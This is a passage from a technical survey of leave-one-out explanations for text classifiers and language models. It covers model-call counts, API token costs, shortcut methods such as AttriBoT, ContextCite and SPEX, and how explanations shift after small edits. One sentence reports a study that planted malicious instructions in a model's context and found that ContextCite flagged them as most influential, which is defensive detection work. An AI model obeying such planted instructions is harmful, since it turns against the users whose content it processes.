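The user's waiting time depends on how much computation the calls need and how many can run at once. The occluded texts are all known in advance, so the software can send them through the model in batches, which shortens the wait without reducing the number of calls. Rahulamathavan and colleagues timed LIME and SHAP on BERT classifiers while increasing the number of altered texts and the batch size together. Going from 256 altered texts to 2,048 raised the computation about 15-fold, partly because the texts were also longer, but the time rose only from 5.67 to 7.39 seconds. Batching helped less beyond that point, and 8,192 altered texts took 113 seconds.

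Some methods benefit less from batching because each step depends on the one before. For example, a method that rescores the text after every removal must finish one round of calls to determine which word to remove before it can start the next. The calls within each round can still run in a batch.

A method that makes fewer model calls can still take longer if its software is slow and runs them one at a time. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) estimated Shapley values for a BERT classifier in two ways. One method adds words to an empty text one at a time in 25 random orders, which takes about 1,000 calls for a 40-token text. The other, KernelSHAP, runs the model on random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the results. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the first method took 128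 seconds per example, while KernelSHAP took 89 seconds with 8,000 subsets.

Companies that sell access to a model through an API usually charge by the token, so batching may shorten the wait without changing the bill. They also charge for the instructions around the text, which the user has to send with every call. If the instructions take m tokens and each word is one token, explaining an n-word text takes n² + m(n + 1) tokens in total. With 100 tokens of instructions, a 20-word text requires 2,500 tokens, of which 2,100 are copies of the instructions. A 230-word text requires 76,000, and the instructions account for less than a third of them. Caching, which stores work from earlier calls, can avoid some of this repetition.

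### How other methods compare

A gradient score needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back through the network to find how each input affects the output. The backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of the forward pass, so the explanation takes about as much computation as three model calls, regardless of the number of words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called the leave-one-out procedure "highly inefficient, especially for longer sentences" and used gradients instead. People who can reach a model only through an API can't compute its gradients.

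This table compares the number of calls for several methods:

| Method | 20 words | 230 words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 231 |
| Leave-one-out, ten replacements per word | 201, plus 20 calls to a language model | 2,301, plus 230 calls to a language model |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shapley values from 25 random orders | about 500 | about 5,750 |
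| Exact Shapley values | about 1 million | about 10⁶⁹ |

The number of calls LIME makes is a setting and doesn't depend on the text's length. Hase and colleagues typically allowed each method 1,000 calls, but according to *LIPEx* (2023), the default in LIME's software is 5,000. Even at the lower setting, leave-one-out makes fewer calls than LIME unless a text has a thousand units or more. However, LIME's altered texts are shorter, because it deletes about half the words on average.

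Averaging over replacement words multiplies the number of model calls by the number of words tried. Hase and colleagues tested 10, 25, 50 and 100 sampled replacements and were surprised to find that 10 worked slightly better than the rest. Even with 10, the method was more than ten times slower than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues tried an average of 791 words per position, which would require almost 16,000 calls for a 20-word text. Pham and colleagues limited the replacements to BERT's ten most likely words and got nearly the same result on the removal test, 0.473 compared with 0.478. The scores for individual words changed more, with an average correlation of 0.72 between the two versions, so using fewer replacements can change which words a user sees highlighted.

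#### Measured computation and running times

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) measured how much computation several methods needed on BERT. Leave-one-out needed about 12 times as much as a gradient score on two sets of short texts, which averaged 21 and 27 tokens, and about 122 times as much on film reviews averaging 835 tokens. Sampled Shapley values needed 22 to 37 times as much as leave-one-out. LIME's computation ranged from less than half that of leave-one-out on one set of short texts to 48 times as much on the other, perhaps because the number of samples differed.

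In one study, leave-one-out's extra computation did not lead to better explanations. With BERT, the best gradient scores beat leave-one-out on all three datasets when averaged over several tests, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotators. Madsen and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews, using a model trained to handle masked words. The ranking therefore depends on the model and the test, and more computation is not evidence of a more faithful explanation.

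The running times below are all for BERT classifiers, on different graphics cards:

| Method | Texts | Seconds per text | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | Restaurant reviews | 3.5 | A100 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | Restaurant reviews | 33 | A100 |
| Shapley values from 25 random orders | Restaurant reviews | 184 | A100 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | Average of 44 words | 15 | RTX 3090 |
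| LIME, 5,000 samples | Average of 441 words | 113 | RTX 3090 |
| LIME, about 1,000 samples | Long medical texts | 18 | RTX 2080 |
| Gradient | Long medical texts | 0.3 | RTX 2080 |

The restaurant figures are from Yang and colleagues, the next two from *LIPEx*, and the last two from Hase and colleagues, who reported 2.5 hours for LIME and 2.5 minutes for gradients on 500 texts. None of these experiments timed leave-one-out. At the speed of the LIME runs in *LIPEx*, leave-one-out would take about 0.14 seconds for the 45 calls on a 44-word text and about 10 seconds for the 442 calls on a 441-word text. The true times would be somewhat longer, because leave-one-out removes one word at a time and so gives the model longer texts than LIME, which removes about half the words.

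Leave-one-out also gives the same scores every time, provided the model's output doesn't vary between runs, while scores from methods that sample subsets do vary. When Yang and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP on the restaurant reviews with different random seeds, the rank correlation between runs was 0.16 with 200 samples, 0.37 with 2,000 and 0.63 with 8,000. A user who wants a repeatable KernelSHAP explanation therefore needs thousands of samples. However, repeatability doesn't measure how well a method captures interactions between words, which are the main reason to use Shapley values.

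### Sampling answers and testing edited copies

All these counts assume that one call returns a probability. If the API returns only a label, the user has to estimate the probability from m runs of each text. When the true probability is p, the standard error of a difference between two such estimates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For p near 0.9, a standard error of 0.025 requires m = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.025² = 288 runs of each version of a text. A 20-word text has 21 versions, so its explanation takes 6,048 calls instead of 21. A 230-word text takes 66,528 calls.

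Even this many calls gives only modest precision. A word with no effect would still score above 0.05 or below −0.05 about one time in 20, so a 20-word text in which no word mattered would have about one such false score on average. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls, or 24,192 for 20 words. At the original standard error, the number of runs per text also rises when the model is less certain, reaching 800 at a probability of 0.5.

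Testing whether an explanation stays the same after small edits to the text multiplies the number of calls again, because each edited copy needs its own explanation. For an n-word text and k edited copies of about the same length, the total is (k + 1)(n + 1) calls, including those for the original. Zhang and colleagues made 18 edited versions of each text, using six kinds of edit at three strengths. Each text therefore needs 19 explanations, which take 399 calls for a 20-word text and 4,389 for a 230-word text. They tested 200 texts from each dataset, so a dataset of 230-word reviews would take about 878,000 calls for each model.

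The two multipliers combine, so running the same test on one 20-word text through an API that returned only labels would take 399 × 288 = 114,912 calls at the precision above. An auditor using such an API would have to test far fewer edits, accept noisier scores or remove phrases instead of words.

### The 64-fold and 636-fold figures

Zhang and colleagues found that the explanations of large decoder models changed less after edits than those of BERT and RoBERTa, but required more compute. With BERT-base set to 1, they give a compute figure of 64 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 636 for one with 70 billion. They calculate it by adding one to the average number of words and multiplying by the compute for a single call relative to BERT.

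The published numbers match the ratios of the models' parameter counts, not that definition. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and 7 billion divided by 110 million is 63.6, while 70 billion divided by 110 million is 636.4. Under the definition, BERT's value for a 230-word text would be 231, not 1, because BERT also needs n + 1 calls. The larger models' values would be about 14,700 and 147,000. The factor n + 1 applies to every model in the comparison, so it cancels when the compute for one explanation is divided by the compute for another.

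A company that already produces leave-one-out explanations with BERT would need roughly 636 times as much compute to produce them with the 70-billion-parameter model. If it currently runs BERT once per text with no explanation, switching to the larger model and adding explanations would increase compute closer to 147,000-fold for a 230-word text.

Parameter counts are also only a rough guide to computation. About 23 million of BERT's parameters are word vectors, which the model looks up instead of multiplying, and leaving these out raises the ratio from 636 to about 800. Instructions also raise the ratio, because a decoder model needs them and a BERT classifier doesn't. In the earlier example with 100 tokens of instructions, a 20-word text required 2,500 tokens rather than 400, which would raise the ratio from 636 to almost 4,000.

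Zhang and colleagues report no measured times or prices, and the ratio of either could differ from the ratio of parameter counts. A small model may leave much of a graphics card idle unless the software uses large batches, while a 70-billion-parameter model often needs several cards. A company choosing between the two would learn more from timing a few hundred explanations on its own texts and hardware than from comparing parameter counts.

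## Estimating the scores with fewer model calls

Exact leave-one-out scores for n units take n + 1 model calls. Several methods estimate the scores with fewer calls or do less work in each call. These methods are rarely necessary for a single short text, but they save a lot of computation when a large model processes a long prompt or an auditor needs thousands of explanations.

### Gradient times word vector

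The estimate that takes the least computation uses the gradient. A model represents each word by a vector e_i. Replacing the word with a zero vector moves it from e_i to 0, and the gradient is the slope of the output at the start of that move. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the drop in the output would be

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

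The software takes the dot product of each word's vector with its gradient, so the whole explanation needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The gradient estimate is inaccurate if the slope changes between the word's full vector and zero. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for a label rise in a straight line from 0 to 4 as a word's vector grows from zero to full size. The label's probability is then 0.50 without the word and 0.98 with it, so the word's true score is 0.48. But near 0.98 the probability hardly responds to small changes in the vector, so the gradient estimate is only 0.07. In log-odds, the estimate equals the true score of 4 because the slope is constant. Scoring in log-odds doesn't fix the problem in general, because a real network's log-odds don't follow a straight line.

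Feng and colleagues used this estimate in 2018 to repeatedly find and remove the least important word in a text. They report that it picked the same words as trying every removal. Their three models, for reading comprehension, sentence pairs and questions about images, all predate BERT. They also checked only the bottom of the ranking, but users mostly look at the top. In later tests on BERT, the rankings were close to random. Even a perfect estimate would give the effect of replacing a word's embedding with a zero vector, which disturbs BERT more than a mask token does.

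### AttriBoT

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, still removes parts of the text but uses less computation to do so. It combines four shortcuts for scoring the passages or sentences in a long prompt.

#### Reusing earlier computation

In a decoder model, the internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing sentence 60 of a 100-sentence prompt therefore leaves the results for the first 59 sentences unchanged. The software can store these results when it first runs the full prompt, then process only the 40 sentences after the removed one. Averaged over all 100 removals, it processes 49.5 sentences per removal instead of 99, which halves the computation.

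This shortcut gives the same scores as the full computation, apart from rounding errors. It fails for encoder models such as BERT because removing one word changes the representations of all the others.

For a decoder model used as a classifier, the saving depends on where the instructions are. Explaining a 20-word text with 100 tokens of instructions takes 2,500 tokens without caching. With caching, it takes 310 if the instructions come before the text but 2,310 if they come after it, because the model then has to process them again for every removal. (These figures leave out the few tokens that ask for the label.)

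#### Removing paragraphs before sentences

The second shortcut reduces the number of removals:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn and score it.
2. Keep the paragraphs with the highest scores and join them into a shorter prompt.
3. Remove each sentence of the shorter prompt in turn and score it.

If a prompt has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each and two paragraphs are kept, the method removes each of the 10 paragraphs in turn from the full prompt, then each of the 20 remaining sentences from the shortened prompt. The model processes 1,280 sentences, compared with 9,900 when each sentence is removed from the full prompt, a 7.7-fold saving. If the number of paragraphs kept stays fixed as the prompt grows, the saving approaches the number of sentences per paragraph.

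The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. This can fail when one sentence supports the response and another in the same paragraph counts against it. The two effects cancel, the paragraph scores near zero, and the software discards both sentences.

The effect of duplicated evidence depends on where the copies are. If both are in one paragraph, removing that paragraph removes both, so it scores highly and is kept. Each copy then scores near zero in the sentence step, as it would with exact leave-one-out. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score near zero and be dropped. The copies would have had low exact scores too, but a user who looks only at the remaining paragraphs won't see the evidence.

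The estimate differs most from the exact score when only one copy remains in the shortened prompt, perhaps because its paragraph also contains another useful sentence. With no duplicate there, that copy gets a high score, whereas exact leave-one-out would give it almost nothing. The high score may be more helpful to the user, but it is not what the software was meant to estimate. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. That works for a passage the search system retrieved twice, but software that looks for identical text would miss a figure that the document restates in other words.

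#### Using a smaller model

The third shortcut computes the scores with a smaller proxy model from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the proxy computes how probable that response is with and without each sentence. This reduces the compute for scoring by the ratio of the two models' sizes, which is a factor of 8.75 when an 8-billion-parameter model replaces a 70-billion-parameter one.

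Using a proxy assumes that the large and small models depend on the same sentences. This is likely to fail when a passage states a fact that the large model learned in training and the small one did not. Trinh and colleagues found that a passage gets a low score when it repeats what a model already knows, so such a passage could score near zero for the large model and high for the proxy. Liu and colleagues also got somewhat worse estimates when they replaced a small Llama model with proxies from different families, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

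Pruning, the fourth shortcut, corrects some of these errors. The proxy scores every sentence, the software keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and the large model rescores those. Keeping 10 of 100 sentences lowers the saving only from 8.75-fold to 8.1-fold, because the large model processes just 10 short prompts. However, it can't recover a sentence that the proxy scored too low to keep.

#### How accurate the shortcuts are

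Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on questions about a supplied text, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the large models. They used about 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). Prompts averaged 38 to 50 units, where a unit was a paragraph for QASPER and a sentence for the other two datasets.

They first computed the exact scores and used a statistical outlier test to find the few units with unusually high scores. They then used average precision to measure how near the top each shortcut ranked those units. For each outlier, this measure takes the units ranked at or above it and calculates the share that are outliers, then averages these shares. If the two outliers in a prompt rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Average precision does not measure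 whether the small and negative scores are right.

The table gives the theoretical saving for the 100-sentence prompt, with Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, alongside the measured results. The correlations and the pruning result are from HotpotQA.

| Shortcut | Theoretical speedup | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing computation | 2 | 1.6 times faster, with nearly all outliers recovered |
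| Paragraphs first, keeping 2 of 10 | 7.7 | Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 8.75 | Scores correlated at 0.94 with the large model's |
| 1-billion-parameter proxy | 70 | Scores correlated at 0.88 with the large model's |
| Pruning with the 8-billion-parameter proxy, keeping 10 sentences | 8.1 | 85% of the outliers were among the sentences kept |

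A few decisive sentences with large scores can produce high correlations even if the proxy ranks the rest wrongly, so the correlations are only limited evidence that its ranking is accurate. The pruning result is easier to interpret. On HotpotQA, where prompts averaged 41 sentences, the proxy discarded about three-quarters of the sentences and lost 15% of the important ones.

When AttriBoT combined reused computation, a small proxy and the paragraph step, it was sometimes more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out. Scoring a prompt then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response, or roughly 0.6 GPU-seconds on HotpotQA instead of three GPU-minutes. At this speed, its average precision in finding the sentences that human annotators had marked as important was only 10% lower than with exact scores. The loss was larger when Liu and colleagues measured agreement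 with the large model's own scores, which is the better test of faithfulness.

For Llama, AttriBoT gave the best accuracy at almost any amount of computation. For Qwen, AttriBoT did not beat ranking sentences by attention weights, which did surprisingly well, with an average precision about 10 points higher than for Llama. Liu and colleagues advise always reusing computation, then trying the paragraph step or pruning, keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences, and using a proxy only if that is still too slow.

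### A sketching algorithm with a proven bound

None of AttriBoT's approximations has a guarantee, but Liaw and colleagues describe an algorithm that does. It adds corrections to the gradient estimate for changes in the slope, and the number of model calls it needs doesn't grow with the number of units.

#### Removing a word gradually

Plain deletion is all or nothing, but calculus needs something that can change smoothly. Liaw and colleagues therefore give each unit i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the unit and 1 removes it. A token's representation after an attention step is an average of vectors u_j from the tokens it can attend to, and they multiply each token's share by 1 − w_j:

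$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j (1-w_j)\, e^{a_j} u_j}{\sum_j (1-w_j)\, e^{a_j}}$$

Here a_j is the attention score for token j. At w_j = 1 the token disappears from both sums, and at 0.5 it counts half as much as usual. Removing a unit completely this way is the same as hiding its position from attention, so the algorithm estimates the scores for that kind of occlusion. These can differ from the scores for plain deletion.

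#### Adding up the terms

Let φ(w) be the model's output for a set of weights, such as the log-probability of its response. With every weight at 0, φ is the output on the full prompt. Raising w_i from 0 to 1 gives the output without unit i, and a Taylor expansion writes that output as a sum:

$$\phi(\text{without } i) = \phi(\text{full}) + c_{i,1} + c_{i,2} + c_{i,3} + \cdots$$

The first term, c_{i,1}, is the slope at the full prompt, and one backward pass gives it for every unit. The second term is half the second derivative, the third is a sixth of the third derivative, and so on. These later terms are harder to compute because the second-order coefficients form an n × n table and the third-order ones an n × n × n cube. The algorithm needs only the diagonal entries, which each involve a single unit, but computing each one separately would take as many calls as leave-one-out.

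Random projections estimate the whole diagonal at once. Suppose there are two units, with this table of second-order coefficients:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The software cannot read the table directly, but it can multiply the table by any list of numbers r by measuring how the gradient changes in the direction r. With r = (1, 1), the product is (5, 3). Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of r gives (5, 3) as the estimate of the diagonal. With r = (1, −1), the product is (3, −1), and multiplying by r in the same way gives (3, 1). The average of the two estimates is (4, 2), the true diagonal. The off-diagonal 1s, which represent the interaction between the two units, cancel in the average because they are added in the first estimate and subtracted in the second.

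With many units and a limited number of random directions, the interactions cancel only approximately, and what remains is noise. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of 1 and −1, so that the same method works for the third and later terms. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the output and the gradient on the full prompt.
2. Choose a random direction and measure how the gradient changes along it, which gives a projection for every term up to a chosen order.
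3. Repeat this for several directions, drop the largest and smallest estimates of each term, and average the rest.
4. Use the same projections to estimate how noisy each unit's result is.
5. Remove the noisiest units one at a time to get their exact scores, and add up the estimated terms for the others.

Exact removal makes sense in the last step because only a few units can be very noisy. A unit's noise comes from its interactions with other units, and the algorithm assumes that the total amount of interaction is limited.

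#### The bound and its condition

For a chosen error level ε, the number of calls is at most proportional to

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

With 99% probability, every estimate is then within a fixed multiple of ε of its true value. Halving ε slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Doubling the prompt's length doesn't increase the number of calls, though each call takes longer.

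Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any method that learns about the model only through the same kinds of measurement (outputs, gradients and their changes along chosen directions) needs at least this many calls in the worst case, up to a constant factor. A method that used other knowledge of how the model works might need fewer.

The guarantee depends on a condition that can be called coefficient decay. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the table of all the coefficients of order r, including those that combine several units, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The condition is that for every B > 0 and every order r,

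$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where α(B) is a number that doesn't depend on r. The proof uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients' size falls by a factor of four from each order to the next, and the error is at most ε times α(4). The condition is what allows the algorithm to ignore the later terms, and it also limits the noise from interactions. Liaw and colleagues call it stability, but it doesn't mean that an explanation stays the same when someone edits the text.

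The classifier whose log-odds fell from 4 to 0 shows how the condition can fail. If w lowers the log-odds linearly, the first four terms contribute probability drops of 0.07, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14, so they grow before they shrink. Adding them one at a time gives estimates of 0.07, 0.21, 0.38 and 0.52 for a true score of 0.48, and the fifth term moves the estimate further away, to 0.59. An output that changes abruptly as a word is gradually removed needs many terms, or may have no usable expansion.

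The constants in the proof are also large. For ε = 0.01 and a 99% chance of success, they give about 114,000 calls, so computing the exact scores by removing each unit in turn would take fewer calls for any prompt with fewer units than that. Each call needs more computation than an ordinary one because it computes several orders of derivatives. Constants in proofs like this are usually pessimistic, so what matters in practice is how few projections are enough on a real model.

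#### The test on Llama 3.2

The only experiment so far used one prompt and the roughly one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The prompt had 12 short news items and a question about what colour a heat-sensitive coating turns when heated. The answer, blue, was in the seventh item. Liaw and colleagues treated each item as a unit and measured the log-probability of the model's original answer.

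The seventh item had the largest gradient, so they removed it exactly and used projections for the other 11, with eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell at each of the four orders measured, as coefficient decay requires. The estimates also varied less between trials than those from an adaptation of Sam Gunn's 2026 method for training data. That adaptation projects the output instead of the gradient and in theory needs roughly log(n)/ε² calls.

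Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that exact removal may be faster for 12 units. The experiment is also a lenient test of coefficient decay, because they kept the seventh item in the prompt when they measured the coefficients. That item mattered most, and removing it was most likely to change the output abruptly.

The algorithm needs access to the model's internals because it changes the attention calculation and computes derivatives through the whole network. Companies that run an open-weight model themselves could use the algorithm with specialised software, but companies that use a model through an API can't.

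### Surrogate models fitted to random removals

A surrogate is a simple model that predicts how a more complicated model's output changes when parts of the text are removed. Fitting it requires only the complicated model's outputs, so this approach also works through an API that returns the necessary probabilities.

#### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind LIME to language models that answer from a supplied text. The software makes copies of the prompt, giving each sentence an even chance of being left out, and records the log-odds of the original response for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these results using LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero. Each sentence's weight in this model is its score.

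In one example about the weather in Antarctica, leave-one-out would need 99 calls for the 98-sentence prompt, but 32 random copies were enough. Although 32 measurements normally can't determine 98 weights, they could here because only two sentences mattered much and LASSO favors solutions in which most weights are zero. If a response draws on dozens of sentences, as a summary of a long report might, 32 copies may be too few.

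The second assumption is that the sentences' effects add up. In the Antarctica example, removing both important sentences changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

#### Whether the weights are leave-one-out scores

Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out scores, but this is true only when units don't interact. Leave-one-out keeps all the other units in place, while a ContextCite weight measures a unit's average effect when about half of the others are missing. The table compares the two for simple classifiers whose output is always 0 or 1. Its weights are those of a linear model fitted to the output itself, with unlimited random copies and without LASSO's shrinkage towards zero.

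| Classifier gives 1 when the text has | Leave-one-out score of each word | Linear weight of each word |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" or "boring" (both present) | 0 | 1/2 |
| "great", "superb" or "beautiful" (all present) | 0 | 1/4 |
| both "not" and "good" | 1 | 1/2 |
| both "never" and "fails", or neither | 1 | 0 |

The last row is an idealised double negative, as in "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing either "never" or "fails" reverses the meaning and removing both restores it, so each word's effects cancel on average. Using more random copies would not bring the two columns closer together.

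This difference makes comparisons between the methods hard to interpret. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and a news summarisation dataset, with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 copies, it matched or beat leave-one-out overall. One measure was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the top one, three or five sentences together. By construction, no method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, so any advantage on this measure must come from removing three or five. The other measure was how well the scores predict the output when a random set of sentences is missing, which is what ContextCite fits its weights to do.

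Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation, but they defined accuracy as agreement with leave-one-out. Each method therefore did well on a measure close to what it was designed to estimate. Leave-one-out scores, or estimates of them, are needed to tell whether a model would give the same response without one passage, while ContextCite is better suited to predicting the effect of cutting much of the prompt.

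When a single passage dominates the response, the choice matters less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the text given to a model, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

#### One surrogate for many prompts

ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes AT2, which uses many examples to learn a single function that estimates the surrogate's weights from the model's attention. Training requires random removals, but new prompts then need none. The method assumes that the relation between attention and the effect of removals carries over from the training examples, so it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Unlike ContextCite, it also needs access to attention weights. Because AT2 learns to predict the effects of random removals, its scores mean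 the same thing as ContextCite's and differ from leave-one-out scores in the same way.

#### Surrogates that include interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) fits a surrogate that can represent interactions between words. The surrogate is a sum of terms, each belonging to a set of words, and a term changes sign whenever one word in its set is removed. The double negative needs only two terms, a constant 1/2 and another 1/2 that belongs to the set "never" and "fails". The total is 1 with both words present, 0 with one missing, and 1 again with both missing.

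This form also gives the exact relation between the two kinds of score. Let c_T be the value, on the full text, of the term for the set T. Removing word i changes the sign of every term whose set contains it, so

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = 2\sum_{T \ni i} c_T$$

A word's leave-one-out score is twice the sum of all the terms that involve it, while its linear weight is twice the term for that word alone. The two differ only by the word's interactions with other words, and a surrogate like SPEX can be used to compute both.

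A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible terms, so SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a telecommunications technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It then uses the pattern of outputs to work out which sets of words have large terms. Kang and colleagues say SPEX can fail if many terms matter.

One test of SPEX used a modified version of the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, in which the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer about pulling the lever 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". The joint effect suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which would have been harder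 to see from separate word scores.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs for randomly masked texts and reads the terms off the trees. The method assumes that when a set of words has a large term, smaller sets within it usually do too. In a check on two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word from a high-ranking set. The idealised double negative is an exception because neither word has a term of its own, and decision trees have difficulty finding such pairs.

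ProxySPEX reconstructed the models' outputs 15% to 25% more faithfully than linear surrogates, which stopped improving as the number of calls rose. But for a text of n words, it used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masked texts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 words. Exact leave-one-out takes 101 calls for the same text, so ProxySPEX is worth the extra computation only for someone who wants to know which words affect the output in combination.

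## How explanations change after ordinary edits to the text

Correcting a typo or cutting a word may change the explanation of a model's prediction, even if the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues found this in leave-one-out explanations in 2018, while studying the effects of repeatedly deleting the word that seemed least important to the model's prediction.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction:

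1. Score every word in the text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model on what remains.
3. If the prediction stays the same, rescore the remaining words and repeat. If it changes, stop and keep the last text that gave the original prediction.

Input reduction often left one or two words that made no sense, although the words left at the end should be the ones the model relies on most. In one example, a reading-comprehension model used a passage about an investment in Nikola Tesla's work to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?". It answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

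Feng and colleagues tested three tasks: SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, which has questions about images. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, leaving the passage, image or first sentence intact. They used beam search to find the shortest possible texts. The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 for SNLI.

They then checked whether people could still do the tasks. For each task, one group of crowd workers answered 200 original examples and another group answered the reduced versions. In a second test, workers chose between a text from input reduction and one of the same length made by deleting random words.

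| Task | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on reduced text | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages. The models had answered all these examples correctly and, by design, gave the same answers to the reduced versions. People did much worse on most of the reduced versions. Except on VQA, they showed little preference for input reduction over random deletion.

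Part of the problem lies in the model rather than the explanation. In one example, the question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage named both teams' practice sites. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, which left a question that no person could answer, but the model's confidence barely changed. A leave-one-out explanation would therefore not highlight "Broncos". Feng and colleagues point out that this would be accurate, because the model was not using the word.

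### A heatmap that shifts while the answer stays the same

Another passage described a contest in which the software brand QuickBooks gave a coffee company a free commercial. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?". Input reduction first deleted "contest". In the shortened question, leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" as the least important. After the procedure deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word, although the model's answer did not change.

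For example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 with both words, 0.90 without "QuickBooks", 0.50 without "advertisement" and 0.88 without either. "QuickBooks" scores zero, but deleting it lowers the score of "advertisement" from 0.40 to 0.02. The difference of 0.38 is the interaction between the two words.

Feng and colleagues distinguish first-order sensitivity (how much an edit changes the prediction) from second-order sensitivity (how much it changes the explanation). When a model has low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to a word, deleting that word shifts the heatmap but barely changes the prediction, so a stable prediction is not evidence of a stable explanation.

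The QuickBooks question is a single example from an LSTM-based model, and Feng and colleagues did not count how often such shifts occur. The shift followed a deletion that left "What company won free advertisement due to?", which few people would type. The example shows that an explanation can change this much, but measuring how often this happens after ordinary edits requires a larger experiment.

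### Flip rate and top-five overlap

Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment and published it in April 2026. Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of texts whose top-ranked word changes after an edit. Write x for a text, x̃ for its edited version and top₁ for the position of the word with the highest leave-one-out score. For N texts,

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{top}_1(x_i) \neq \text{top}_1(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr]$$

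The expression after the sum is 1 if the two positions differ and 0 if they match.

The flip rate suits interfaces that highlight one main reason, but it ignores how much the scores change. If the top two words score 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change in either score can cause a flip. If the top word's score falls from 0.61 to 0.05 and every other word scores below 0.05, there is no flip.

Their second measure, top-five overlap, is less sensitive to such near-ties. It divides the number of words that appear in both top fives by the number that appear in at least one. If four of the five words match, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

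### The results for six models

Zhang and colleagues compared two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoder models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, AG News (news items in four topics) and IMDB (full-length film reviews). They edited each text in six ways at three strengths, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of its characters or words. This gave 64,800 comparisons across the six models.

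| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate | Average if label unchanged | Average top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
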